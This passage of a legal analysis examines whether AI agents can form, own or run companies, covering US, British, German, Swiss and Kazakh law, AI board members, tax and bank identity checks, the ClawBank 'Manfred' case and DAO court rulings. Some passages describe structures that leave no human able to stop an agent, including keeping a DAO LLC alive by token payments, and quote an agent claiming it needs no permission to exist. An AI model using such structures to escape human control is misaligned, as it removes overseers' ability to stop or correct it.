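The limit is also practical, because a manager who breaches its duties to the company may have to pay damages, and the agent has no money of its own to pay them. If Ruth's operating agreement named the agent as manager, a court would probably read the clause as an instruction that Larder follow the agent's decisions, and would look for a legal person to bear the manager's duties.

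Ruth could satisfy the definition by naming Pantry as Larder's manager and having Pantry follow the agent's instructions. Pantry is legally a person, so Larder would have a valid manager to name in its annual report. Special statutes may make this workaround unnecessary. Wyoming and Tennessee let blockchain programs manage some LLCs, and Delaware has proposed a company managed by an AI agent.

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* argues that legislatures should eventually go further and make AI systems legal persons to let them manage businesses. To qualify, a system would have to distinguish itself from the rest of the world, think without detailed human control, learn in pursuit of its goals and act on what it has learned. The proposal excludes corporations because their failures can do more damage to the economy. It would also require federal registration, enough capital to cover liabilities,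 and rules for removing an AI manager.

### English, German and Swiss law

The most promising British legal form for software is the limited liability partnership (LLP). It protects its members from its debts and lets them choose its internal rules almost freely. An LLP needs two members, and both can be companies. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* suggests that two corporate members could agree to treat an AI agent's acts as the LLP's own.

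The members would still have to approve its accounts and official returns. If they were British companies, each would need a human director, though the same person could serve both. A pair of foreign companies like Larder and Pantry might not need a human director at all.

The same paper considers what would happen if both members left at once. British law can make a member personally liable for debts if it carries on an LLP's business alone for more than six months, but no rule automatically closes an LLP that has too few members. With no members, there would be nobody to hold liable, and the LLP could in theory continue, though probably not for long. A creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because no member was left to approve its accounts.

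German lawyers have argued about memberless companies for more than a century. A GmbH, the German limited company, can lose its only member, for example when the owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. In 1915, Max Hachenburg argued that such a company could continue indefinitely. Most German lawyers now accept a memberless company only for a transitional period before dissolution, though they disagree about whether dissolution starts automatically.

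One argument against a permanently memberless GmbH is that it would have nobody to make decisions. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* replies that software could now make them. This reply is less persuasive because German law allows only humans to be directors, and a human director could refuse to carry out the agent's decisions even in a GmbH without members. Litigants might challenge the restriction under the constitution, though Germany's Constitutional Court upheld a similar rule in 2016.

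Swiss companies need at least one human at the top, and that person cannot delegate the duty of overall supervision. Software may make the management decisions, and the human may do very little in practice but still risks personal liability. A corporate director who properly delegates management to human managers is liable only for failing to choose, instruct or monitor them carefully. Courts might not extend that protection to a director who delegates management to software. A shareholder could promise to cover the director's losses, which would make it easier to find a willing director.

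*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes making the human's power explicit. An AI system would run an operating company. A human would control the holding company above it, which would have the right to veto decisions and shut the system down. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the European Union.

Critics might object that the people behind the holding company could escape responsibility. Brensing answers that courts can disregard a company's separate legal status when somebody uses the company to evade legal obligations. Brensing's design is much safer than Bayern's because somebody inside the structure can stop the agent. But a veto is only useful if its holder understands what the agent is doing and has time to intervene.

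### AI systems on boards

Some organizations have announced that an AI system has joined their board. In 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, said that VITAL, a program for assessing life-science companies, would vote on its investments. Hong Kong law allows only people and companies to be directors of a private company, and at least one director must be a person, so VITAL could not legally be a director. It could have only the influence the human directors chose to give it. They could agree never to invest without its approval, but they could drop that policy at any time. The firm later said the program had observer status.

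Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company avoided the problem by creating the post of AI observer for a system called Aiden Insight. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, describes how the system follows board discussions live, identifies the main themes and offers recommendations. An observer advises a board without being a director, so using Aiden is legally much like inviting a consultant to the meeting.

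Kazakhstan went further in October 2025, when its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented a system called SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations and the fund's board decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). Marabai's *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that SKAI would vote on strategic and financial matters. SKAI took part in its first meeting in October, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

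The appointment is hard to reconcile with Kazakh company law, which allows only a "natural person" to be a member of a board. The fund defended it by citing a special statute that lets its sole shareholder, the government, elect the board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the firm Unicase, replies that this statute covers who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. General company law also still applies wherever the special statute has no rule of its own. Ospanov has the better argument, because if the power to elect directors removed every limit on who could serve, the government could also appoint a company, which ordinary Kazakh company law does not allow.

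SKAI's participation also creates procedural problems. Kazakh directors may not delegate their work, but a human has to upload SKAI's documents and, when the board votes by post, sign its ballot. A court might treat this as delegation. It would also have to decide whether SKAI's ballot counts towards the minimum number needed for a valid vote.

Few people could bring the question to court. Under the rules Ospanov describes, a director can challenge an improperly made decision if they missed the meeting or voted against the decision, and a shareholder can do so if the decision harms them or the company. The only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, so a dissenting director is more likely to bring a challenge. The board's decisions can include large bond issues and the sale of major shareholdings, and Ospanov still advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in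 case a court cancels a decision because SKAI took part.

The fund still treats SKAI as part of the board. In May 2026, the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange reported in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* that the board had eight members. In August, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* listed seven humans and SKAI. It described four of the humans as independent directors but SKAI only as a member, although the fund had told the exchange in 2025 that SKAI was independent. SKAI's independence was always doubtful, because the system runs on a supercomputer belonging to a company in the fund's portfolio.

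If SKAI's vote counts, SKAI could turn a four-to-three split among the humans into a tie by voting with the minority. But any five humans who agree can outvote it, and the government can remove it from the board.

### The humans each structure still needs

The table assumes that an AI agent makes the everyday business decisions.

| Structure | Human the law still requires | What that human can stop |
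|---|---|---|
| Memberless LLC, if valid | No owner. Delaware requires a human contact for the registered agent. | Nothing inside the company, because the contact only receives messages |
| Two LLCs that own each other | The same as for a memberless LLC | Nothing inside either company |
| LLC with blocked voting | The same contact. The members can be humans or companies. | One member can block changes or ask a court to dissolve the company, but cannot overrule the agent |
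| Delaware corporation with a board | At least one human director | The board can overrule the agent or stop using it |
| British company | At least one human director | Everything if that director sits alone, but corporate directors can outvote a human |
| British LLP with two corporate members | None in the LLP itself. A British corporate member needs a human director. | That director can oppose the arrangement, and can withdraw the member if in control of it |
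| German GmbH | At least one human director | The director can refuse to carry out the agent's decisions |
| Swiss corporation or LLC | At least one human director or managing officer | That person can take management back from the agent |
| Swiss foundation | At least three human trustees, usually under a public authority's supervision | The trustees can stop the agent, within the foundation's purpose |
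| Cayman foundation company | No human director or supervisor, but a licensed or authorized secretary | The secretary can resign but does not run the business |
| Kazakh joint-stock company | Human directors only | A majority of the board can reject the agent's advice |

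## What registries, tax offices and banks check

Company law lets an LLC operate without a human manager, and may let it operate without a human owner. But a business usually needs more than registration. Ruth's storage company, Larder, needs a tax number, and it needs a bank account unless all its customers and suppliers will use cryptocurrency. In the United States, the registry that creates a company often doesn't require a human's name, but the tax office and the bank both do.

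### Filing the company's papers

ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, says that its agent formed a company in Ohio in 2026. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021) requires "one or more persons" to execute the articles, the short document that creates an LLC, and deliver them to the secretary of state. The articles give the company's name and the name and street address of its statutory agent (Ohio's term for a registered agent). The statutory agent must also sign a written acceptance of the appointment. The section does not require the articles to name a member or manager.

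Whoever executes the articles is the organizer. The organizer doesn't have to own any part of the company and often works for a firm that files papers for clients. An AI agent can fill in the form, and a court would probably treat the filing as the act of whoever was using the agent. If nobody had authorized the filing, a court might have to decide whether any "person" had executed the articles.

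Most US registries only check that a filing is complete, that the company's name is available and that someone has paid the fee. They do not investigate who will control the business. *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* (Pape, 2026) describes an $11 million scheme that exploited these limited checks, in which eight people pleaded guilty. The fraudsters changed business registry records or invented new ones, then opened accounts as the payee at about 30 financial institutions.

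When a registry accepts papers prepared by software, the filing at most creates a company. The registry has not ruled that software can own it. Who owns the company depends mainly on the operating agreement, which the registry normally never sees.

### The tax number

An Employer Identification Number (EIN) identifies a business to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. A company needs one to employ staff, and banks usually ask for it. The application, Form SS-4, must name a "responsible party". The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* defines a responsible party as someone who owns, controls or exercises effective control over the entity and directly or indirectly manages its money. The responsible party "must be a person, not an entity", unless the applicant is a government body.

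The IRS rule is stricter than the rule for LLC managers. Ruth can name her second company, Pantry, as Larder's manager because company law counts Pantry as a person, but she can't name it as the responsible party because the IRS uses "person" here to mean a human being.

She also can't solve the problem by paying a cousin to be listed as the responsible party. The State of Connecticut's *IRS Information* states that a nominee, someone with authority to act in name only, can never be the responsible party, and that an individual with authority to bind the company must sign the form. If the agent controlled all the money and the cousin controlled nothing, the application would be inaccurate.

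An AI agent could still complete the online application, as an accountant's assistant could. The application asks a series of questions, and an IRS staff manual compares it to popular tax preparation programs. It requires the responsible party's US tax number, and anyone applying on a company's behalf needs an authorization signed by the taxpayer.

In March, the IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2026) revised the staff guidance on handling applications from foreign founders who have no US tax number and cannot get one. The change may help these founders, but it doesn't help AI agents, because the responsible party must still be human.

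The company must also report any change of responsible party within 60 days, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025). If Ruth leaves Larder on 1 March, it has until 30 April to name a successor, but under Bayern's technique there is no successor. Larder would keep its number, but the IRS's records would still list Ruth, who would no longer have any say in the business.

### Ownership reports

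Until 2025, a company formed by an AI agent would have found it hard to comply with federal ownership reporting rules. The Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 statute against anonymous shell companies, required most small companies to report every individual who owned at least 25 percent of them or had substantial control. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to identify the individual who filed their formation papers and, if it was someone else, the individual mainly responsible for directing the filing.

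In March 2025, the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report, and they can leave out owners who are US persons. Larder would therefore not have to report. A Cayman foundation company registered in Delaware might have to, even though it would be more closely supervised than Larder.

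Britain, by contrast, has tightened its checks. Since 18 November 2025, anyone becoming a company director has had to verify their identity with Companies House, the British registry, or through an authorized firm. Existing directors had up to a year to comply. The same reform covers "people with significant control", who include anyone with more than 25 percent of the shares or votes. Since March 2024, the registry has also had the power to question and reject suspicious filings.

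Every British company needs at least one human director, so an AI agent cannot incorporate one without a human who has passed the identity check. Companies House doesn't check who makes the decisions, so a director who follows an agent's advice on everything can still pass. The rule on significant control also has gaps. A company can truthfully report that nobody has significant control if five people own 20 percent each and none of them controls it in another way.

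### The bank's identity check

Federal rules against money laundering require US banks to identify the people who own or control a company when it opens an account. According to Vantage Bank's *Who's Behind the Business?*, the bank collects the name, date of birth, home address and tax or identity number of every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, and of one "control person" with significant control over its operations. The company must name a control person even if nobody owns 25 percent.

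That last requirement is difficult for a memberless company. Larder could truthfully say that no individual owns a quarter of it, but it could not name an individual who runs it. Increase (2026), which provides banking services through software, uses the same two tests in its account terms and also requires whoever opens the account to certify that the information is true.

Ruth could pass these checks if she opened the account before she left. She would still be the only owner, with the power to change the operating agreement, so she could truthfully name herself to the bank and on the tax form. Identity rules are therefore a weaker barrier to Bayern's technique than they first appear, because the founder can complete most of the paperwork while still in charge.

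But some checks recur. Increase's terms let the bank ask for more information periodically, and a bank that learned Ruth had gone would want to know who had replaced her. If Larder had no answer, the bank could close the account. The agent could avoid this by keeping Larder's money in a cryptocurrency wallet, as the storage program in Bayern's 2014 essay does. But many suppliers accept only dollars, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into dollars generally check their customers' identities too.

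### Manfred and Aineko LLC

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank announced that its AI agent Manfred had formed a company. Justice Conder, a developer from Kent, Ohio, created ClawBank. According to JBizNews, ClawBank cited the registration of an Ohio company, Aineko LLC, in its post on X and said that Manfred had not been directly instructed to form a company. The names come from Charles Stross's 2005 novel *Accelerando*, in which the entrepreneur Manfred Macx owns a robot cat called Aineko.

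The cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk reported the announcement the same day. According to TradeBytes (2026), which summarizes that report, Manfred applied to the IRS for an EIN and held a cryptocurrency wallet and a federally insured bank account. In an emailed statement to CoinDesk, Conder said that "to the company's knowledge" this was the first time an AI agent had "autonomously initiated and completed" the formation of its own corporation. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, also quotes Conder as saying that Manfred could already transact in more than 30 cryptocurrencies. The trading feature Conder had built it for was not ready.

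The software may well have filled in the forms. It is harder to judge how much Manfred decided for itself, because Conder had built both the agent and its tools. ClawBank also had a commercial reason to make the event sound dramatic, since it used the same post to announce that other agents could now form companies through its service.

Accounts of who signed the papers conflict:

- BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells blockchain infrastructure, says that no human signed the founding documents. It then explains that the tax form requires a human responsible party and that the bank would have needed a human's identity documents.
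- Claw Times says that an AI agent can incorporate a company if a human co-signs the initial filing, but also that the LLC "belongs to the agent itself".
- Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says that Conder signed as "legal guarantor".

None of the three reproduces the articles, the tax application or the operating agreement.

"Legal guarantor" is a puzzling description, because Ohio's articles have no such role. Conder might have signed as the organizer or accepted appointment as the statutory agent, but neither role would make Conder liable for Aineko's debts. Conder might also have signed a separate promise to cover the company's debts, perhaps to its bank. Rentier Digital says Conder would be liable if the company broke a contract, but under limited liability that would normally be true only if Conder had signed such a promise and it covered the contract.

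The responsible party's identity is also unclear. As BlockEden.xyz points out, either ClawBank gave the IRS a human's name, Conder's or someone else's, or the application contained something the IRS would consider inaccurate. The first is more likely because the online form requires a human's tax number. It would also fit ClawBank's description of the company, quoted by BlockEden.xyz, as operating within "existing U.S. frameworks" with ownership and tax rules still applying.

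It is also unclear who owns Aineko. The articles in Ohio's register should show who signed them and who accepts court papers, but they don't have to name the members. The operating agreement would probably name them, but ClawBank doesn't have to publish it. The most likely owner is Conder or Fraction Software LLC, the company through which Conder built ClawBank. The agent could be the owner only if Ohio law accepted software as a member, and an accepted filing doesn't establish that it does.

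It is also unclear who owns the bank account. BlockEden.xyz says it is in the company's name, but JBizNews reports that Manfred's manifesto, published in April, mentioned a bank account before the agent registered the Ohio company. If that order is right, the account must have belonged to Conder or another legal person, rather than Aineko, when it opened.

The IRS already requires a company's responsible party to be a human with real control. If Conder owns Aineko and can switch Manfred off, Conder meets that requirement. If nobody meets it, the number issued within seconds shows only that an automated system missed the problem. BlockEden.xyz therefore overstates the event's importance when it argues that the IRS now has to choose between refusing numbers to companies without a human responsible party and quietly accepting that the human who deployed an agent can fill that role. It also lists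 federal ownership reporting among Aineko's legal difficulties, but FinCEN had exempted Ohio companies more than a year earlier.

A post on Manfred's X account read, "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent." In law, a precedent is a court decision that guides later courts, and no court had considered Aineko. Rentier Digital contrasts the bank account with a remark made 53 days earlier by Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Armstrong had said that AI agents could not open bank accounts because they would fail the identity check, and he was right if a human passed the check for Manfred.

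### Services that require a human owner

Meow, a US financial technology company, offers almost the same process but is open about the human's role. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced on 28 May that an AI agent could form a company and open its bank account in one conversation. It also said that "Each agent can run its own LLC", but Meow's instructions make clear that the LLC's owner is human.

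Meow's *Form Your LLC in Claude* describes a founder setting up a company through Anthropic's model Claude. The founder pasted in a one-line request, and Claude asked what type of company to form, in which state, under what name, and who the beneficial owner was. The founder chose a Delaware LLC, then verified the owner's identity on a phone through another company, Plaid. Plaid handled the founder's Social Security number, driver's licence and selfie, and sent Claude only a token confirming the result. The founder typed no prompts after that.

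The agent can do much of the rest. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* describes a process in which the agent signs up with a business email address, finds the passcode that Meow sends there, enters it, and then sends the human owner a link to the identity check. Meow says the check requires a human "by design, not by limitation".

Founders without a US taxpayer number can verify their identity with a passport and proof of address, according to Meow's *Founder Identity Verification*, but Meow's partner bank decides case by case whether the passport is enough. The agent does not apply for the taxpayer number on the founder's behalf.

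The owner can also limit what the agent does with the money. By default, agents cannot move money on their own, according to the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money*. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* explains that a business can raise the transfer limits and remove approval steps, or require human approval for any large sum. A founder who loosened these controls enough would be in the same position as Ruth when she still owned Larder but the agent ran it. The bank would know who the founder was, even if she never looked at the account.

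A service called Clawprint describes the same division of roles more explicitly. According to its listing on ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to AI agents, the agent "operates the business" while a human "sponsor" is the legal owner. The sponsor must be a US citizen or resident, pass an identity check and maintain oversight. The operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. Clawprint advertises a Wyoming LLC, a tax number and a bank account within three to ten days, for about $150 upfront and then $10 a month. The marketplace flags the add-on as suspicious, so the listing is poor evidence that the service works. But the legal model it describes is ordinary, and Aineko could well work the same way.

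An agent can also run a business without forming a company. Andon Market is a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. The start-up behind it, Andon Labs, was already a company with human founders. It could hold the shop's money and sign contracts with landlords, suppliers and staff, so Luna did not need its own company. A customer with a complaint about a purchase would have a claim against the business behind the shop, even if the receipt named Luna.

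### What registries have said about AI applicants

No registry appears to have publicly refused or queried an application because an AI agent prepared it. This isn't surprising, because an online form completed by software looks much like one completed by a clerk, and a registry that doesn't ask who owns a company has little reason to notice that the owner might be a program. An application that named "Manfred, an AI agent" as organizer would be a better test, because the registry would have to decide whether Manfred was a person.

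The closest thing to a registry's view comes from Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, whose office registers companies. In July 2026, she and John Nay, the founder of the AI company Norm Ai, wrote an article in *Fortune* arguing for a new type of company that an AI agent would manage. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the proposal with Nay's 2023 argument that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by an AI agent.

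The article shows that the official in charge of Delaware's company registry, the best known in the country, takes the possibility seriously and would prefer the legislature to deal with it. It is not guidance on how the registry's staff should treat applications under current law. Some legislators in Ohio, where ClawBank says Manfred registered Aineko, want to rule out legal personhood for AI.

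## Unregistered groups and blockchain organisations in court

People can create a legal entity without registering anything. If Ruth and two friends buy disk space together, resell it and split the takings, they are probably a partnership, even if they never call it one. AI agents that cannot own a company might try to use the same rule by acting together until the law recognizes them as a group. The closest cases involve decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run on blockchain programs. US judges have allowed lawsuits against several unregistered DAOs, but in each case the participants were people and companies.

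### Partnerships and unincorporated associations

Federal courts in California decided the leading cases, so California's definitions matter most. A general partnership exists when two or more persons carry on a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". An unincorporated association is defined more broadly as a group of two or more persons who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, so a chess club can be one. California lets both kinds of group sue and be sued in their own names.

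The main danger of a partnership is that each partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts. Suppose the storage venture loses a customer's files and owes the customer $90,000. The customer can collect the whole amount from Ruth, who would then have to recover $30,000 from each of her friends. If the three had formed an LLC, the customer could normally have collected only from the company.

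Both definitions require "persons". A company can be a partner, but software could join only if the law already treated it as a person. If Ruth and her friends each used an agent to run their part of the venture, the three humans would still be the partners.

The outcome is less clear if the agents arranged the venture themselves without their users' knowledge. People can become partners without intending to, but a court would look for conduct showing that they meant to do business together. Ruth's case would be weaker if she had noticed the shared income and let the arrangement continue.

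### Ooki DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a cryptocurrency trading platform through their company, bZeroX LLC. Customers could bet on prices with borrowed money. Whoever held the platform's administrator keys could change its code, suspend trading and move customers' funds. In August 2021, the founders handed the keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders would vote on how to use them. Kistner said on a public call that regulators would then find the founders could do nothing, because "we've given it all to the community".

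The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives trading, sued the DAO in September 2022 for running an unregistered exchange that did not check its customers' identities. It settled separately with the founders, Bean and Kistner. The law firm Skadden (2022) explains that the settlement order made them personally liable as members of the DAO and for controlling the old company. The CFTC reasoned that people who voted with their tokens had joined a for-profit association, and that members of such an association are liable for its debts.

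The DAO had no address and no officers, so the CFTC sent the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in the DAO's online forum. Soon afterwards, somebody posted in the forum about the lawsuit and what to do next. Nobody appeared in court for the DAO. Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, filed arguments that it could not be sued. They said that a DAO is a technology, and that suing one was like holding the internet liable.

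Judge William Orrick rejected this in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2022). The CFTC could have sued bZeroX over how it used the keys, so it could sue the group that took them over. Orrick then applied California's test for an unincorporated association:

- **Two or more persons:** the DAO consisted of its token holders, and nobody argued that they were not persons.
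- **Mutual consent:** anyone who did not want a say in running the DAO could sell their tokens or give them away.
- **A common lawful purpose:** the holders' shared purpose was to govern the DAO, even when they disagreed about a particular vote.
- **A common name and fairness:** everyone called the group Ooki DAO, and if the platform was breaking federal law, "someone must be responsible".

On the third point, the outside groups objected that California courts had held that street gangs are not unincorporated associations because they have no common lawful purpose, and that the CFTC was accusing Ooki DAO of breaking the law. Orrick answered that running an exchange is lawful if the operator follows the rules. The objection would have made little difference anyway, because the federal definition of an association does not require a lawful purpose, and a group that meets that definition can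 be sued over federal rights even if it lacks the capacity to be sued under state law.

Orrick also accepted service through the chat box and forum. But the CFTC had told the court at a hearing that Bean and Kistner held tokens, and Orrick had ordered the CFTC to serve them too. Because two of the people behind the group had received the papers, the ruling is weaker support for suing a group through its website alone.

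The DAO still did not respond, so Judge Orrick ruled against it by default in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He fined the DAO $643,542, the statutory maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations, ordered it to stop breaking the law, and approved the removal of its website. The order also permanently banned the DAO from trading and registration, according to *Statement of CFTC Division of Enforcement Director Ian McGinley* (McGinley, 2023).

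In a default judgment, the court assumes the facts in the complaint are true. Orrick refused to adopt the "findings of fact" that the CFTC drafted, so no court has tested the CFTC's account of how the DAO worked. It is also unclear from the judgment whether an individual token holder would have to pay the penalty if the DAO did not.

### bZx DAO and Lido DAO

Customers of the same platform brought a second case. In November 2021, a hacker emailed one of the platform's developers a Word document containing malware. The hacker used the malware to steal the developer's private key and then about $55 million of customers' cryptocurrency. Nineteen customers, who had lost between $800 and $450,000 each, sued the DAO and people they said were its partners. The DAO had approved a compensation plan, but the customers said full repayment would take thousands of years.

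In *Christian Sarcuni, et al. v. bZx DAO, et al* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the US District Court for the Southern District of California held that the customers had described a general partnership. Token holders could propose and vote on how to run the business, and could vote to pay themselves from its treasury. Burns therefore treated everyone who held a token as a partner. He let the claims against Kistner and two investment firms continue, but dismissed those against bZeroX, which had dissolved before the theft, and against another company that was not alleged to have held tokens or helped manage the DAO.

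The defendants called this a "radical expansion" of partnership law, since a small token holder might owe millions. Burns replied that they could have registered the DAO as an LLC and had chosen not to. That is a good answer to the founders, who made that choice, but it is much less convincing for somebody who later bought a few tokens on an exchange and had no say in its setup.

Lido DAO raised the same problem on a larger scale. Lido pools customers' Ether, a cryptocurrency, and puts it up as collateral to help run the Ethereum blockchain. It keeps 5 percent of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023, sold them at a loss and sued Lido, arguing that it should have registered the tokens as securities. The founders were abroad or impossible to find, so Samuels also sued four investment firms as Lido's partners.

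A company called Dolphin CL argued in court that Lido was only software that nobody owned or managed. Judge Vince Chhabria (2024), in *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al*, answered that the complaint described "the actions of an entity run by people". The complaint alleged that Lido's token holders voted, and that Lido kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 employees. Chhabria noted that the investment firms did not "have the audacity" to make Dolphin's argument.

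The firms argued instead that Lido did not work like a partnership. A new partner normally needs the consent of all the others, but anyone could buy Lido tokens. Chhabria replied that partners can change this rule by agreement, which can be implied. Since the founders had designed Lido so that people could join by buying tokens, it was reasonable to infer that they had agreed to admit partners this way. The same reasoning would also cover a group whose members admit newcomers automatically through software.

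Samuels claimed that only token holders with enough tokens to take a meaningful part in running the business were partners. On that basis, Chhabria kept three of the firms in the case. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, had bought $70 million of tokens and announced that it would take part in governance. Chhabria dismissed Robot Ventures from the case because Samuels had alleged only that it bought tokens.

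The rulings therefore disagree about who belongs to an unregistered DAO:

| Case | Legal form | Who belonged to the group | How far the case had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFTC settlement with Ooki's founders | Unincorporated association | Anyone who voted their tokens | Settlement |
| Ooki DAO | Unincorporated association | Token holders, apparently including those who never voted | Default judgment |
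| bZx DAO | General partnership | Every token holder | Before trial, with the alleged facts assumed true |
| Lido DAO | General partnership | Founders and holders able to take a meaningful part, though the evidence could change this | Before trial, with the alleged facts assumed true |

Chhabria's approach is fairer to small holders, but it is harder to apply. A holder with 2 percent of the tokens might be powerless in one vote and decide the next. The approach also leaves buyers unsure of what they are joining. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that a token buyer who becomes a partner could face almost unlimited liability for the group's past conduct. This may overstate the risk, because Chhabria pointed to a California rule that may protect new partners from liability for what happened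 before they joined.

Neither partnership ruling settled who would ultimately pay. A commentator quoted in DL News stresses that Chhabria's decision only let the case continue and does not bind other courts. Practical advice has still been consistent. Hoppe (2026), in *What Are the Legal Risks of Running a DAO*, advises DAOs to use a registered entity because courts often classify unregistered ones as general partnerships.

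### Arbitrum DAO and the frozen Ether

A 2026 dispute showed that a court order can affect people who vote in a DAO even if nobody has decided the DAO's legal status. Hackers had stolen cryptocurrency from the Kelp project, and about $71 million of it was frozen on Arbitrum, a blockchain network governed by a DAO. The DAO planned to release the money to help compensate the victims.

Families with unpaid court judgments against North Korea wanted the stolen money. Public reports blamed the theft on the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team, so the families argued that the money was now North Korean property. A federal court in New York allowed their lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, to serve the DAO with a restraining notice, which forbids the recipient from moving disputed property. Gerstein posted the notice in the DAO's forum, addressed to "Arbitrum DAO". According to the news service Coinlive,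 the families' court papers described the DAO as a "partnership" that could be liable.

Token holders who voted to release the money might therefore have violated the notice. Aave, a lending business that was due to receive the money, asked the court to cancel the notice. Judge Margaret Garnett changed it so the transfer could go ahead. The order, as quoted by the news digest index.vn, protected anyone "voting with regard to that on-chain transaction". About 91 percent of the votes cast had already favoured the release.

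The Defiant describes Garnett's order as procedural, since it left the main dispute over the money unresolved. The order does not establish that Arbitrum DAO is a partnership. But Garnett saw a need to protect the voters as well as the DAO, which suggests that a restraining notice addressed to a group can put its participants at risk. If Ruth had an AI agent vote her tokens, she could hardly defend herself by saying that software cast the vote.

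### A group with no human participants

None of these courts decided whether a group made up only of software could exist in law. The question did not arise in Ooki's case because nobody denied that the token holders were persons. Burns described bZx DAO as controlled by "real and legal persons". Chhabria came closest to addressing the question. He rejected Dolphin's argument because the complaint described people running Lido, but he did not say what would follow if there had been none.

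The definitions suggest that a hundred agents without any human or company behind them could not form a partnership or an unincorporated association, because they would not be "two or more persons". The same would apply to the groups that agents have announced on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, unless the agents' users count as the members. A judge would probably look for the people who deployed the agents, own their servers or benefit from their work, as Orrick looked for whoever held Ooki's keys.

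Courts use the fairness part of California's test to decide whether to recognize a group of members, and it does not turn software into a member. An advocate for the agents could still rely on it, since it may seem unfair to leave customers with nobody to sue if a group of agents cheats them. But customers would gain little from winning against a group that could not own anything, and they would do better to sue the humans behind it.

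Fairness helps agents even less when they want to sue. California law lets an association sue as well as be sued, so a DAO with human members could go to court over a broken contract. But in the Ooki case, Orrick recognized the group because customers and regulators needed someone to hold responsible. A group of agents that wanted recognition for its own benefit would have to explain why fairness requires it, and it would still need members who are persons.

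Groups that include both people and agents are easier cases. If two people and 98 agents run a business together, the two people can form a partnership, but the agents would not become partners. The agents' votes would most likely count as the acts of whoever owned the tokens or used the agents. Burns inferred that defendants who took part in bZx DAO's decisions must have held its tokens, because only holders could vote. A court could use similar reasoning to connect an agent's voting wallet to the person who funded it.

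### Statutes that give a DAO limited liability

Several legislatures have given DAOs a way to avoid partnership liability. Vermont was the first, in 2018. An LLC there that relies on blockchain technology for a material part of its business can also use it for some or all of its governance. The company still needs at least one member. Software can carry out decisions under the operating agreement, but the law does not make the software a member.

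Wyoming went further in 2021 by creating the DAO LLC, which needs at least one member. As first enacted, the law let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" company, as long as somebody could update the programs running it. A company that approved no proposals and took no action for a year would dissolve. An AI agent might avoid this by approving one small payment every eleven months. The legislature amended the act in 2022, so a founder would need to check the current text for further limits on running a DAO without humans.

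Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022, and the Marshall Islands began registering DAOs as LLCs the same year. Utah, which JD Supra mentions in its account of the bZx ruling, created a separate type of entity in 2023. A California bill for decentralized nonprofit associations failed, as *Is A DAO A General Partnership, Unincorporated Association, Or Nothing At All?* reports.

These statutes mainly change how a group can make decisions and who pays its debts. They don't make software a legal person. An agent might run a Wyoming DAO LLC, but the LLC would need a legal person as a member, unless it could legally exist without members.

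Wyoming's 2024 act on decentralized unincorporated nonprofit associations (DUNAs) looks more promising for a large group of agents. A DUNA can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts just because they are members. It can use blockchain programs to govern itself. Members can form a DUNA by agreement, which a court may infer from their conduct, so no registry has to accept an application. But it must have a common nonprofit purpose and at least 100 members.

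### One hundred agents try to form a Wyoming association

Suppose 100 AI agents, each with its own cryptocurrency wallet, decide to pay for repairs to free software that they all use. Each contributes $50, for a total of $5,000. They publish rules, approve them unanimously and declare themselves a DUNA.

The purpose is acceptable, because paying for free software can be a nonprofit aim. The agreement might be acceptable too, since the rules are public and every wallet has signed them. The attempt fails on membership, because members must be persons and the agents are not. An association with 100 wallets therefore has no members unless the law attributes the wallets to somebody else.

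If 100 people each told an agent to join on their behalf, the association could be valid. Those people would be its members, having used their agents much as they might use an online form. They would hold the votes, and any of them could replace their agent or tell it to vote differently. If some had told their agents only to "look after my software", a court would have to decide whether that included joining an association. Losing even one member would leave the group below the required 100.

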